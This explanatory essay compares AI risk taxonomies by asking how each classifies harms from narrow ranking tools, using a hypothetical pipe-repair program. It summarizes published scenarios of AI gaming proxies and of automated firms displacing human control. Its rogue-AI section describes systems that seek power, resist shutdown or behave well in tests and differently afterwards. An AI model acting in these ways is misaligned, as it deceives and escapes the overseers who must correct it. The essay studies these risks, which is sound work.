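# How taxonomies of societal-scale AI risk classify harms from narrow tools

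## Narrow optimizers and what it means to classify their harms

A taxonomy of AI risk is a set of defined categories that together should cover the ways AI could cause harm. Published taxonomies differ in what they sort by. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the harm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside sort by source, into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Kasirzadeh separates decisive from accumulative paths to catastrophe. Much of this literature focuses on advanced, autonomous systems, but algorithms that are neither have been causing harm for years. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, point to documented cases in health care, finance, policing and recommendations. Many of the programs in those fields score a large number of items and put the highest-scoring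 ones at the top. How well the taxonomies handle harm from such programs depends first on what such a program is.

### A score and a set of options

A narrow optimizer, or narrow tool, is a system that searches for or ranks options by a fixed score in one domain, and does not plan or act in the world to reach goals. In symbols:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} s(x)$$

Here X is the set of options, s(x) is the number the system assigns to option x, and x* is the option with the highest number. The formula has no term for what happens after the system outputs x*.

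Suppose a water company has 1,000 lengths of old pipe and a crew that can dig up ten a month. Its program gives a pipe one point for each year of age and ten points for each recorded repair. A 50-year-old pipe with nine repairs scores 140. An 80-year-old pipe with five repairs scores 130. The program works out all 1,000 numbers, sorts them and hands the top ten to an engineer, who decides where to dig. (Picking ten instead of one changes little. The options become sets of ten pipes, and a set's score is the sum of its members' scores.)

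Suppose the tenth pipe on the list scores 125. Another 80-year-old pipe across town has also leaked five times, but residents reported only three of the leaks, so the company recorded three repairs. That pipe scores 110 and misses the list. The engineer sees only the ten listed pipes, not all 1,000, and so has no reason to notice the omission. Recorded repairs are a proxy for leaks, meaning a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people care about. The street floods even though the arithmetic was correct and nobody meant any harm.

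A tool like this involves three roles, though one firm can fill all of them. The creator builds the tool, the deployer (the water company) puts it into service, and the user (the engineer) acts on its output.

Real problems add constraints and usually have far too many options to score one by one, so the software has to search, but the formula barely changes. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 31 tasks from paid industrial projects in operations research, the discipline that plans things like routes, stock and schedules. It writes every task as maximizing an objective over a space of possible decisions, subject to a check that the decision breaks no hard rule. When the goal is to minimize a quantity, it flips the sign.

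### Selection, control and degrees of agency

An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing its own actions over many steps. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* explains how this differs from ranking. In selection, the system can directly try any option and get feedback on it, trying one option does not change how good the next one is, and only the final output matters. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, a search method that proposes a solution, scores it and tries again. In control, the system gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly every path and keep the best one, because each turn changes which turns it can make next.

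The pipe program selects. Scoring pipe 412 does nothing to pipe 413.

Demski concedes that selection and control are hard to separate. A chess program searches through thousands of moves, which is selection, to play one game well, which is control. Demski tries several sharper definitions and finds problems with each. Perfect feedback can't define selection, because the standard method of training neural networks uses noisy feedback and still looks like selection. A better test is whether only the end result counts or every step does, but that test would class natural selection as control. Demski ends by suggesting that the two terms may describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

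This applies even to the pipe program. Within one month, the program only selects pipes. But when the crew patches the 80-year-old pipe on the list, the company records another repair, and the next month that pipe scores 140 instead of 130, while the pipe with the unreported leaks stays at 110. Over a year, this loop between the company, the crew and the program keeps sending repairs to the same streets. It might well look like steering to an outside observer, although nothing in the program represents that outcome or aims at it.

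More recent work treats agency as a matter of degree. Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. Underspecification is the extent to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the extent to which it affects the world without a human in between. Long-term planning involves making decisions that depend on one another over time. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. In their example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system does all of this when given a topic.

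The pipe program rates low on three of the four characteristics. Its makers specified exactly how to score, an engineer reviews its list before anyone digs, and it doesn't plan. It rates high on goal-directedness because all it does is maximize a quantifiable objective. This sense of "goal", the function s(x) in the formula, is easy to confuse with an end that a system pursues by choosing what to do next. A narrow optimizer has no goal in the second sense.

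*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science and derives four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because it affects nothing beyond a simulated board. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 on every dimension except generality, where it gets 2. The paper has a separate class of environment, called "mediated", for systems that can influence the world only through people who interpret their output and act on it. The pipe program belongs there, with perhaps 2 for efficacy, and 1 for autonomy because it automates a single task.

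The Waymo scores also show that a narrow system can be an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives self-driving cars as its example of narrow systems, and they are narrow in the sense that they do one kind of job. But they also choose their own actions, thousands of times per trip. A narrow optimizer must have a narrow task and must not choose its own actions in this way.

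If the company connects the list directly to a dispatch system and removes the engineer, the directness of impact increases considerably. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the same comparison in finance, between a program that recommends trades and one that executes them. But automatic execution adds no planning. Chan and colleagues say many factory robots are highly autonomous but still lack agency, because they work within the factory's confines and affect only the product they are making. A fixed rule that carries out the top-scoring option is closer to the robot than to the self-driving car, though it can do harm much faster than a list that an engineer has to act on.

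### Why the boundary blurs in 2026

*The AI Agent Index* (2025) distinguishes chatbots, which often cause harm when a person acts on their output, from agents, which can cause it directly. By 2026, a single product often does both. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tool use as connecting a language model to the world, and lists delegating complex computations to specialized systems as one of its purposes. Many of these systems are narrow optimizers.

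The operations-research benchmark is a practical example of this mixture. Wang and colleagues gave eleven language models the original client materials, let them question a simulated client, and left them to formulate the problem, write the code and deliver a decision. The average run took between 41 and 120 turns, depending on the model. In the main set-up, the most reliable model delivered solutions that broke no hard constraint 88 percent of the time. The models were doing an agent's work by any definition, but one of the techniques the researchers list is calling a general-purpose solver, which only maximizes the formula it receives.

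Suppose such an agent draws up a delivery schedule that leaves one district without medicine. The solver would have returned the same schedule if a person had typed in the same formula, so to that extent the harm has the same structure as the water company's. The agent matters because it may have chosen the proxy, whereas a person chose the water company's. Wang and colleagues call a proxy a "surrogate objective" when an agent designs its own scores or weights to stand in for the client's full objective. Anyone classifying the harm has to decide whether to classify it by how the solver used the formula or by where the formula came from.

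### When a harm is societal in scale

The taxonomies concern harm to whole societies, so one bad month of pipe repairs does not qualify. Critch and Russell define societal-scale harms as those that occur on the scale of an entire society, and they also count harm to individuals and groups when it is sufficiently widespread. This addition matters a great deal for narrow tools. A ranking program is unlikely to bring down a country suddenly, but hundreds of companies can use the same formula at once, and a small error in it then reaches millions of people. If most of a nation's water companies bought the pipe program, the neglected streets might add up to a societal harm. It is unclear how many streets that would take, since the definition gives no threshold for "sufficiently widespread".

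### Accidents, misuse and structure

For some years, people usually divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act with malice, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division leaves out too much because it focuses on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed, when the chain of causes is often much longer.

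Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways of 1914 as their historical example. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive fears into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the trains contributed. If they did contribute, the harm fits neither the accident nor the misuse category, because the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a third category, structure, which covers how a technology shapes the incentives and surroundings in which people decide, and how incentives shape the technology in turn. For instance, better data processing might let one state track another's hidden missiles, which would put the second state under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

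A fatal crash in early 2018, involving a self-driving car that Uber was testing, shows how incentives influence technology. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

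Misuse, accident and structure each imply a different remedy. Someone who sees misuse will try to change a malicious person's motives or access, while someone who sees an accident will want a more careful or more competent engineer. Someone who takes the structural view suspects that replacing any one person would leave the risk about the same, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to regulation, liability law and shared norms. They offered structure as a complement to misuse and accident, and the three overlap. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, so a reader could reasonably classify it under either.

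### Four tests for a taxonomy

That difficulty is one of several that a scheme can run into, and four questions bring them out.

The most basic test is coverage, which is whether the harm fits the definition of some category. A harm can fit a definition without resembling any of the taxonomy's examples, since those mostly reflect what its authors happened to be worried about. Under the old division into misuse and accident, the harm from the railways fits neither category.

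Two careful readers should also be able to agree on which category a harm belongs in. If they would choose differently, the label depends on who applied it and gives little information about the harm. Using the same terms doesn't guarantee agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "systemic risks" as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy, but it warns that the European Union's AI Act uses the term to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

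Especially for narrow tools, a taxonomy should let readers classify a harm without assuming that the tool has goals. A category reserved for systems that pursue their own aims either excludes the pipe program or includes it by describing it falsely. That false description draws attention away from the people who chose the score. Chan and colleagues think that some algorithms have a degree of agency, but they insist that this shifts no responsibility from humans to the system. There is even less reason to shift responsibility to a program that produces a sorted list.

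A category should also guide action by pointing to someone who could have prevented the harm. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting AI risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. This scheme is exhaustive, people would apply it consistently, and it assumes nothing about the goals of machines. It is still useless, because they hold that a taxonomy is valuable only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. The person or body able to prevent the harm may be an engineer or, for a structural harm, a regulator or legislature. A category that leads only to "society" or "incentives" gives nobody in particular a way to act.

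A scheme can serve its purpose and still fail one of these tests. The division into misuse and accident suits an official deciding who may obtain a dangerous system, or an engineer checking whether a car can detect pedestrians, but it has no category for the railways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales help a regulator match oversight to a system's powers. The pipe program would accurately score low on nearly all of them, but none of them would record a flooded street.

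## The accountability taxonomy of Critch and Russell

Critch and Russell designed their taxonomy to pass the coverage test by construction. It uses a decision tree with five yes-or-no questions and six end points, and every societal-scale harm in which AI played a part must fall under one of the six. When Critch announced *TASRA* in June 2023, he called the tree the paper's most important figure and hoped the paper would make a case for finding risks by logically exhaustive argument.

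### Fault trees and exhaustive branches

The idea comes from safety engineering. According to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*, Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 to evaluate the safety of the launch control system for Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. An analyst starts with the event to avoid, the "top event", and works backwards to the faults that could bring it about. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, describe how "gates" join these faults together. An OR gate lets a failure through if any one of its inputs fails, an AND gate only if all of them do. Suppose machine D fails when part A fails and at least one of parts B and C fails too. Then:

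$$D = A \cdot (B + C)$$

Here the dot means "and" and the plus sign means "or". Engineers can work out the remedy from the formula, since D keeps running as long as A works, or B and C both work.

Critch and Russell borrow one principle from this method. Each branching point in a tree tests some condition, and if the branches leave no possibility out, the end points (the leaves) must cover every case. A yes-or-no question leaves no possibility out. Let H be the set of all societal-scale harms from AI, let Q₁ to Q₅ be the sets of harms for which the answer to each question is yes, and let a superscript c mark the harms for which the answer is no. The six types are then:

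$$T_k = H \cap Q_1 \cap \dots \cap Q_{k-1} \cap Q_k^{\,c} \quad (k = 1, \dots, 5), \qquad T_6 = H \cap Q_1 \cap \dots \cap Q_5$$

The first "no" determines a harm's type, and a harm that never gets a "no" is Type 6. A harm can have only one first "no", so the types don't overlap.

This guarantee follows from logic alone and needs no knowledge of AI. Fault trees used in practice don't offer it. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the faults in a fault tree are not exhaustive, because analysts include only those they judge realistic. Removing a fault from a machine can also prevent the top event, whereas the tree in *TASRA* takes the harm as given before the first question, so changing an answer only moves the harm to another leaf. For example, if a company discovers the damage its product is doing and keeps selling it, the harm moves from Type 3 to Type 4 but is not prevented.

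### The five questions

The tree applies whenever AI technology "precipitates harm at a societal scale". Its questions run in this order:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Is a unified group, such as a company, military or social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| 2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
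| 3. Do the creators expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| 4. Do the creators intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference |
| 5. Are the creators primarily state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponization |

Five yeses lead to Type 6, state weaponization.

All five questions are about people, not about whether the system plans, learns or acts by itself, so the same tree applies to a program that sorts a list and one that runs a factory. Critch and Russell say that their types classify harms from "AI or algorithms more broadly".

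The water company's pipe program, for example, could cause any of the first four types of harm, even if the scores and the floods were identical in each case. Suppose one vendor sells it to most of a country's water companies, and neglected streets flood in hundreds of towns. If the vendor thought of the program as a small aid to scheduling, the harm is Type 2. If the vendor promoted it as the solution to the nation's leaks and saw no danger, the harm is Type 3. If the vendor knew that some districts rarely report leaks and sold it anyway, the harm is Type 4. If instead every water company wrote its own version of the formula, no unified group created it, so the harm is Type 1.

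This suits narrow tools well, because nobody has to attribute goals to the program to classify what it did. It also means that the type alone explains very little about how the harm happened, so an investigator who wants to know why the streets flooded still has to look at the formula.

### The six types and the seven stories

Critch and Russell illustrate the first four types with seven fictional stories. Only one of the seven clearly needs agents.

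**Type 1** covers technology built by many separate creators, as in a tragedy of the commons, where many people each take a little from a shared resource and together ruin it. The real-world example in *TASRA* is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and sent US share prices plunging.

In story 1a, "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about a person using social media, purchases and other data that anyone can find or buy. Employers use it to predict whether an applicant will be arrested in the next year. People who resemble past convicts struggle to find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and since unemployment predicts property crime, it flags the unemployed. News of the arrests spreads on social media and becomes new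 data for the algorithm, which makes it even harder for those people to get jobs. The algorithm is a narrow tool that makes predictions, and employers and police create the feedback loop by acting on them, as the repair crew did with the pipe program.

Story 1b, "The Production Web", is the one that requires agents. Software that can plan starts out by recommending business decisions to managers, then manages their staff directly, and an engineering version learns to upgrade it. Fully automated companies outcompete the rest, and some of them, in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing, form a self-sufficient loop of production. By the time people agree that these companies' objectives conflict with human survival, everyone depends on them for basic needs, and arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen are dwindling. A program that only recommended decisions could begin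 this story, but the ending requires systems that run companies and negotiate deals with one another for years.

**Type 2** is harm from technology that its creators never expected to have a large impact. In story 2a, "Hate Speech Leak", a social media company trains a text generator to produce hate speech for testing a filter. The filter works well, but the collection of insults leaks, and people around the world start using them. The generator fits the definition of a narrow optimizer only loosely, since it writes text instead of ranking options, but it certainly doesn't need to be an agent, because the harm comes from the leaked text file.

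"The Indulging Advice Bot", story 2b, is about a free chatbot for people under stress. It does well in a six-month test and then spreads until more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It often advises them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. One person who hears this might think about quitting a job and then forget it, but whole groups of friends hear it at once and quit together. Again, the harm doesn't require an agent, because a program that always picked the reply past users rated highest from a fixed list could do the same damage. The creators missed the problem in their test because they didn't recruit groups of friends.

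**Type 3** is harm from technology that its creators expected to have a large, beneficial impact. Both stories involve proxies. In story 3a, "The Cynical Email Helper", a company with over a billion users offers suggested replies along with private explanations of why each reply is a good idea. The helper gets positive feedback whenever a user sends its suggestion. Nervous users send more suggestions, so the explanations increasingly warn that somebody might take offence, and people become secretive and easily hurt. The helper is a narrow optimizer whose proxy is the number of suggestions sent, similar to the engagement scores that rank social media feeds. A rule that favours whatever users accepted last time is enough to produce this result, though from outside it may look like a campaign to frighten people.

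Story 3b, "The Corrupt Mediator", is harder to classify as involving a narrow tool or an agent. Governments use a program to negotiate treaties, and the program learns strategies that increase engagement. It settles short-term disputes to the satisfaction of the staff involved while making the agreements ever more complicated, until the governments can't conduct foreign affairs without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent. The program is a narrow tool if it only suggests clauses and is scored on how pleased the negotiators are that day, with the dependence as a side effect, but it is an agent if it complicates one treaty to gain more work on the next. The story fits both readings, and its type in the taxonomy is the same under either.

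**Type 4**, willful indifference, covers harm that a system's creators anticipate and accept as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit. In story 4, "Harmful A/B Testing", the fictional company X-corp uses an automated system to test product settings and keep those that attract more users. The system finds settings under which users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but X-corp never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. One employee gets an outside non-profit to audit the company, but the auditors can't decipher the system. No law requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and the company continues with the same strategy.

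This is the purest narrow optimizer of the seven. In the notation of the pipe program, X is the set of possible settings and s(x) is the number of users that setting x brings in. The system applies settings without human approval, but it does no planning beyond searching for the setting that brings in the most users.

Types 5 and 6 have no stories, since Critch and Russell think criminal use is easy to imagine. They mention delivery drone software modified to carry explosives and a therapy algorithm whose goal is altered so that it inflicts trauma. The therapy algorithm could easily be a narrow optimizer with changed scoring. Type 6, state weaponization, covers AI that states deploy in war, civil war or law enforcement.

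### The lawful user

Types 2 to 6 all depend on what a technology's creators expected or intended. A technology with no unified creator has no single intention to classify, so Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types are not exhaustive. With this hedge, the tree is logically sound as long as each question has a definite answer.

It can be hard to say whether "the creators" expected a substantial risk when the creator is a company, because its members may have expected different things. At X-corp, some employees saw the harm coming, while the managers preferred not to look. *TASRA* puts the story under Type 4, which implies that the creators did expect a substantial risk, but there is a decent case for Type 3. A smaller problem is that Type 5, "criminal weaponization," can include lawful acts, since a "no" to the fifth question means only that the creators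 are not primarily state actors. A private security firm that lawfully builds an armed drone for its own guards would fall under Type 5 because it intends harm and isn't a state.

The taxonomy has a more serious difficulty with harms caused by users. A firm might build a program that predicts which tenants will pay their rent late, so that landlords can send them reminders. If thousands of landlords instead used it to reject applicants, in a country where that is legal, a large group of people could no longer rent a home. The landlords did not create the program, are not criminals, and don't act for a state.

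The taxonomy can still classify the harm. The firm is a unified creator, so the answer to question 1 is yes. It expected only a modest effect on how landlords send reminders, so the answer to question 2 is no, and the harm is Type 2. But this label describes the firm's mistaken forecast and leaves out the landlords, whose decisions kept people out of their homes. If the firm had foreseen those decisions, the harm would be Type 4, and the label would describe the firm's indifference instead.

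Including the landlords in Type 1 could turn it into a residual category for everything with many users. The tree's wording gives some support for including them, because the description of Type 1 mentions the technology's "creation or use", although question 1 is about who is accountable for creating it. If use counts, the landlords' responsibility is very diffuse. But the same is then true of almost any popular product, including the advice bot, which half a generation used, and the email helper, which a billion people had. Type 1 could therefore absorb most of Types 2 and 3.

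The stories don't show which reading is right. In 1a, scientists develop an algorithm and release it free of charge, and the public adopts it. The creators of a chatbot do the same in 2b, yet that story is classified as Type 2 rather than Type 1. Perhaps the "scientists" in 1a are researchers scattered over many institutions, but Critch and Russell don't say so. When they introduce Type 2, they note that both Type 1 stories already show how a technology's reach can grow when people copy it or modify it in ways its creators probably didn't intend.

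They also hesitate over a real case, Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that users quickly goaded into producing hate speech. In a footnote in *TASRA*, they suggest that Tay might be Type 3 "or perhaps Type 5", and that the later trouble with Microsoft's Bing Chat may be similar. Type 3 fits because Microsoft meant well, whereas Type 5 depends on the users' intentions. The tree's questions are about creators, so Type 5 shouldn't be an option. It shouldn't be an option for the adapted delivery drone either, unless whoever adapts a system counts as the creator of a new one.

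That last move would solve only part of the problem, because a criminal who rewrites a drone's software has arguably created something, but a landlord who rejects an applicant after reading a score has not. The classification is even odder for a single large user than for thousands of small ones. Suppose one national housing agency, run as a private charity, buys the rent program and uses it to reject applicants. One organization made the decision, so responsibility for the use is not diffuse, but the tree still classifies the harm by what the software firm expected.

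So the taxonomy is still exhaustive when the user acts lawfully, in the sense that every harm reaches a leaf. But the leaf no longer matches the person accountable, which is a serious failure in a taxonomy based on accountability. A possible repair is to go through questions 2 to 4 again for the deployer and the user. The rent program would then be "bigger than expected" for the firm and, if the landlords knew what they were doing to the people they turned away, "willful indifference" for the landlords. The drawback is that one harm would have several types.

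Type 1 is formally a residual category, because it is defined by the absence of a unified creator. But interacting algorithms from many companies are a real source of harm, and a scheme based only on creators' intentions would leave them out.

### From exhaustive to useful

Critch and Russell admit, with their prime-number example, that an exhaustive taxonomy is not necessarily useful. They defend their own tree by arguing that accountability bears directly on where to look for new risks and which policies might work. In particular, they say it brings out risks from unanticipated interactions among many AI systems and from deliberate misuse. The claim about interactions seems right. By their account, most research papers on societal-scale risk up to 2023 focused on a single misaligned system. Anyone who takes a "no" to question 1 seriously has to imagine a harm with no single culprit, as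 in the production web.

Some of the interventions Critch and Russell recommend fit narrow tools better than others. For Type 1, *TASRA* proposes regulating algorithms as governments regulate food and drugs. It uses the analogy of lead in food, which is imperceptible in any one meal but does noticeable damage as it accumulates. The analogy works well for a small error in a widely used score. Critch and Russell also want institutions that monitor how algorithms behave collectively across the world, and a new technical discipline to help those institutions.

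Regulators could use computing power to decide which systems to oversee. Critch and Russell cite April 2023 testimony by Jason Matheny, then head of the research organization RAND, who suggested that companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters. These thresholds would miss a program that scores job applicants, which can do widespread damage with a tiny fraction of that computing power. Critch and Russell also think regulators could classify algorithms with something like UML, a standard language for diagramming computer systems and the way people interact with them. That approach would cover the applicant-scoring program.

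For Type 2, Critch and Russell want AI systems to predict their own impact and behave more conservatively when many copies are running. A bot that sends one person to Central Park for lunch gives that person a pleasant walk, but a million copies doing the same would badly overcrowd the park. The pipe program can't predict its impact or count its copies, but its vendor can count licences, and Critch and Russell allow for human overseers who do this kind of work.

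The technical remedies for Type 3 assume systems more capable than narrow tools. One is the assistance game, in which an AI system tries to serve a person's preferences, is uncertain what they are and learns about them from the person's behaviour. The hope is that such a system would have less reason to deceive its user or to resist being turned off. A narrow tool such as the list of pipes can do neither. The better advice for such a tool comes from the email story, and it is to check the proxy against what the creators care about. The creators in that story wish that they had asked users how they felt about their email, and had measured that separately from how much they used the product.

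The remedies for Type 4 harms are outside audits, enforceable industry norms, and systems that people can understand. These suit narrow tools at least as well as agents, since a fixed score is often easier to inspect than a long chain of actions. But a narrow tool can also be opaque, as X-corp's system is.

To prevent criminal modification, Critch and Russell suggest adding a filter to a program and then scrambling the code so that nobody can remove the filter. Their example is software that describes images but refuses to describe people. The most rigorous scrambling methods were too inefficient for practical use in 2023, and even a perfect one would not stop harmful uses that the seller permits. Critch and Russell offer less against state weaponization. Computer scientists can refuse to build lethal autonomous weapons, and AI might help states negotiate, though Critch and Russell call the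 second idea a long shot.

### Yampolskiy's matrix and later uses of the tree

Critch and Russell compare their taxonomy mainly with an earlier one, Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). It classifies AI systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and by the cause (someone's intent, a mistake, the environment or the system itself), which gives eight categories.

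Critch and Russell call this scheme useful but not exhaustive, because it presumes that the creators of a system share one intention. The creators may share no intention when several systems with different objectives interact. The criticism is fair, though Yampolskiy mentions that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each of them is safe. He places this among the dangers of self-improving AI, so his point does not cover simple trading programs.

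Yampolskiy's matrix, however, handles users better than the tree does. Deliberate harm after deployment includes a person who orders an AI to do something dangerous, or a hacker who flips the sign of a fitness function so that a system meant to cure cancer tries to maximize the number of cases. In the notation used for the pipe program, s(x) becomes −s(x), and the optimizer works as well as before. Mistakes after deployment include a user who gives a careless command, so the matrix has a cell for the careless lawful user, which the tree lacks. Callous landlords who know what they are doing fit the matrix less well, since they have made no mistake and may not wish anyone harm.

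The matrix is less suited to narrow tools that stay narrow. Its category for mistakes before deployment includes badly chosen weights in a fitness function, and the pipe program could go there. But the danger Yampolskiy describes for "Tool AI", meaning systems that only answer questions in one domain, is that they might try to acquire more computing power at any cost, which would make them agents.

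*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects existing taxonomies, and its 2026 version includes 1,725 risks extracted from 74 documents, including *TASRA*. It cites *TASRA* as an example of a "causal framework", which sorts risks by how, when or why they arise, as opposed to a "domain framework", which sorts them by the kind of harm. Slattery and colleagues found that the categories in causal frameworks were too broad to create a shared understanding by themselves. The pipe program is an example of this problem, since "Type 2" could equally mean flooded streets, leaked insults or mass resignations.

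Slattery and colleagues started their own causal taxonomy from Yampolskiy's matrix, which they considered simple, comprehensive, well defined and highly cited. After three rounds of revision, they had three variables: whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each variable also has an "Other" option for mixed or unclear cases, so this taxonomy too has a residual category. When coding who caused each risk, they put about a fifth of the risks in "Other".

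Slattery and colleagues coded every risk from *TASRA* as caused by either humans or AI. The variable they used for this does not record whether the humans were one company or many, so the database omits the distinction that defines Type 1.

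## Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort harms by the source of the danger, whereas Critch and Russell sort them by the people behind a technology. One of the four sources is the AI system itself. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and wrote for a wide audience. For each source, the paper includes fictional stories, a list of remedies and a "positive vision" of a world with the problem under control.

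"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" covers a narrower subject than societal-scale harm. It uses "catastrophe" to mean an event with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and "existential catastrophe" to mean one from which humanity could not recover. Street flooding caused by a program's faulty list of pipes would meet neither definition, even if most of a country's water companies used the program.

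### Four sources and four causes

Hendrycks and colleagues pair each of the four sources of risk with a kind of cause. They cite Yampolskiy's matrix for these causes but leave out its other dimension, which is when a system becomes dangerous.

| Source | Kind of cause | What it covers | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | People deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm | Biosecurity, restricted access, detection of misuse, liability for developers |
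| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competition pushes states or companies to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it | Safety regulation, human oversight, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Accidents that grow out of complex systems and the organizations behind them | Safety culture, audits, staged release, layers of defence |
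| Rogue AIs | Internal | Systems that pursue goals against our interests | Keeping AI out of high-risk settings, off-switches, research on control |

Malicious users range from lone terrorists to governments. An AI model could help people with little training make a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that number. A regime could also use AI surveillance and propaganda to make its rule permanent. The discussion also covers people who aren't malicious. Some companies use AI to make customers spend more at the expense of the customers' well-being, which Critch and Russell would probably call willful indifference. A well-meaning research team might publish a biological model that somebody else could use to develop weapons. Some of the remedies suit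 narrow tools, such as tighter controls on access to AI for biological research, but the proposal on legal liability applies only to developers of general-purpose AI.

An AI race is a collective action problem, in which each competitor makes a sensible choice but everyone ends up worse off. Suppose military leaders think more autonomous weapons bring a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AIs, but holding back brings a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If they see the war as a fight for survival, they may well accept the 10 percent risk. Companies face a milder version of this choice when they replace staff with AI to keep up with rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that people would eventually lose the skills to manage without AI, and they think failing to stop such races is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

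*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also describes the race as natural selection among AIs. It calls traits "selfish" when they expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. This vocabulary is confusing for narrow tools because most readers will take "selfish" to imply a motive, while the paper uses it to describe an effect on people. An AI that takes over a task and leaves many people jobless has behaved selfishly in this sense, even if it has no concept of a human. The pipe program would be selfish too if the water company dismissed its planners after buying it.

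Organizational risks are accidents that can happen even without malice or competitive pressure. Examples from Hendrycks and colleagues include the Challenger shuttle, which exploded in January 1986 after the space race had largely faded, and Chernobyl, a state-run plant with no competitors. They follow the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee every interaction between the parts. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators a critical valve was closed.

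If some accidents are unavoidable, the main task is to stop them from growing, so the remedies include several layers of defence with different weaknesses, gradual release of new systems, a chief risk officer, and internal auditors who report directly to the board. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that at least 30 percent of a lab's research scientists should work on safety.

### Tools, agents and rogue AIs

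Hendrycks and colleagues regard rogue AIs as a risk unique to AI, whereas malice, competition and organizational failure make many technologies dangerous. They define rogue AIs as "systems that pursue goals against our interests", and in their abstract they describe the problem as controlling "agents far more intelligent than humans".

The section on malicious use distinguishes agents from tools. Tools, such as hammers, toasters and toothbrushes, are things people use to pursue their own goals. Agents act on their own to achieve open-ended goals, for example by trading shares for profit, steering a car to where it needs to go or trying to win a game. By this standard, the pipe program is a tool.

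Most of the ways an AI might go rogue require an agent, so they don't apply to a narrow tool such as a program that sorts a list. One is goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it adapts. A means can become an end, for example, as happens to people who first want money for what it buys and later want it for its own sake. Another is power-seeking. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which has a reason to protect itself because it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. A system might also deceive its makers by behaving well in tests and differently afterwards.

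Most of the proposed remedies are also designed for agents. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI systems to refuse open-ended instructions such as "make as much money as possible". They also propose a shared international off-switch, legal liability for cloud companies whose computers host rogue agents, and research into whether models report their internal states honestly. They would keep AI out of places where shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, such as critical infrastructure. A water network is critical infrastructure, but the company could switch off the pipe program at any time and go back to a paper map.

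### Proxy gaming and Goodhart's law

Proxy gaming is the only rogue-AI mechanism that the paper illustrates largely with tools. A system games a proxy when it does well on a measurable stand-in for people's goal but badly on the goal itself. People also game proxies. In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi tried to get rid of the city's rats by paying residents for each tail they brought in, but residents cut off the tails and let the rats live.

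Hendrycks and colleagues connect such cases to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They find this too simple and prefer the version that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. Before there was a reward for tails, a rat tail was good evidence of a dead rat. The reward gave people a reason to produce tails without killing rats, so tails stopped being good evidence.

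The link can also weaken when nobody reacts to the score at all. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error:

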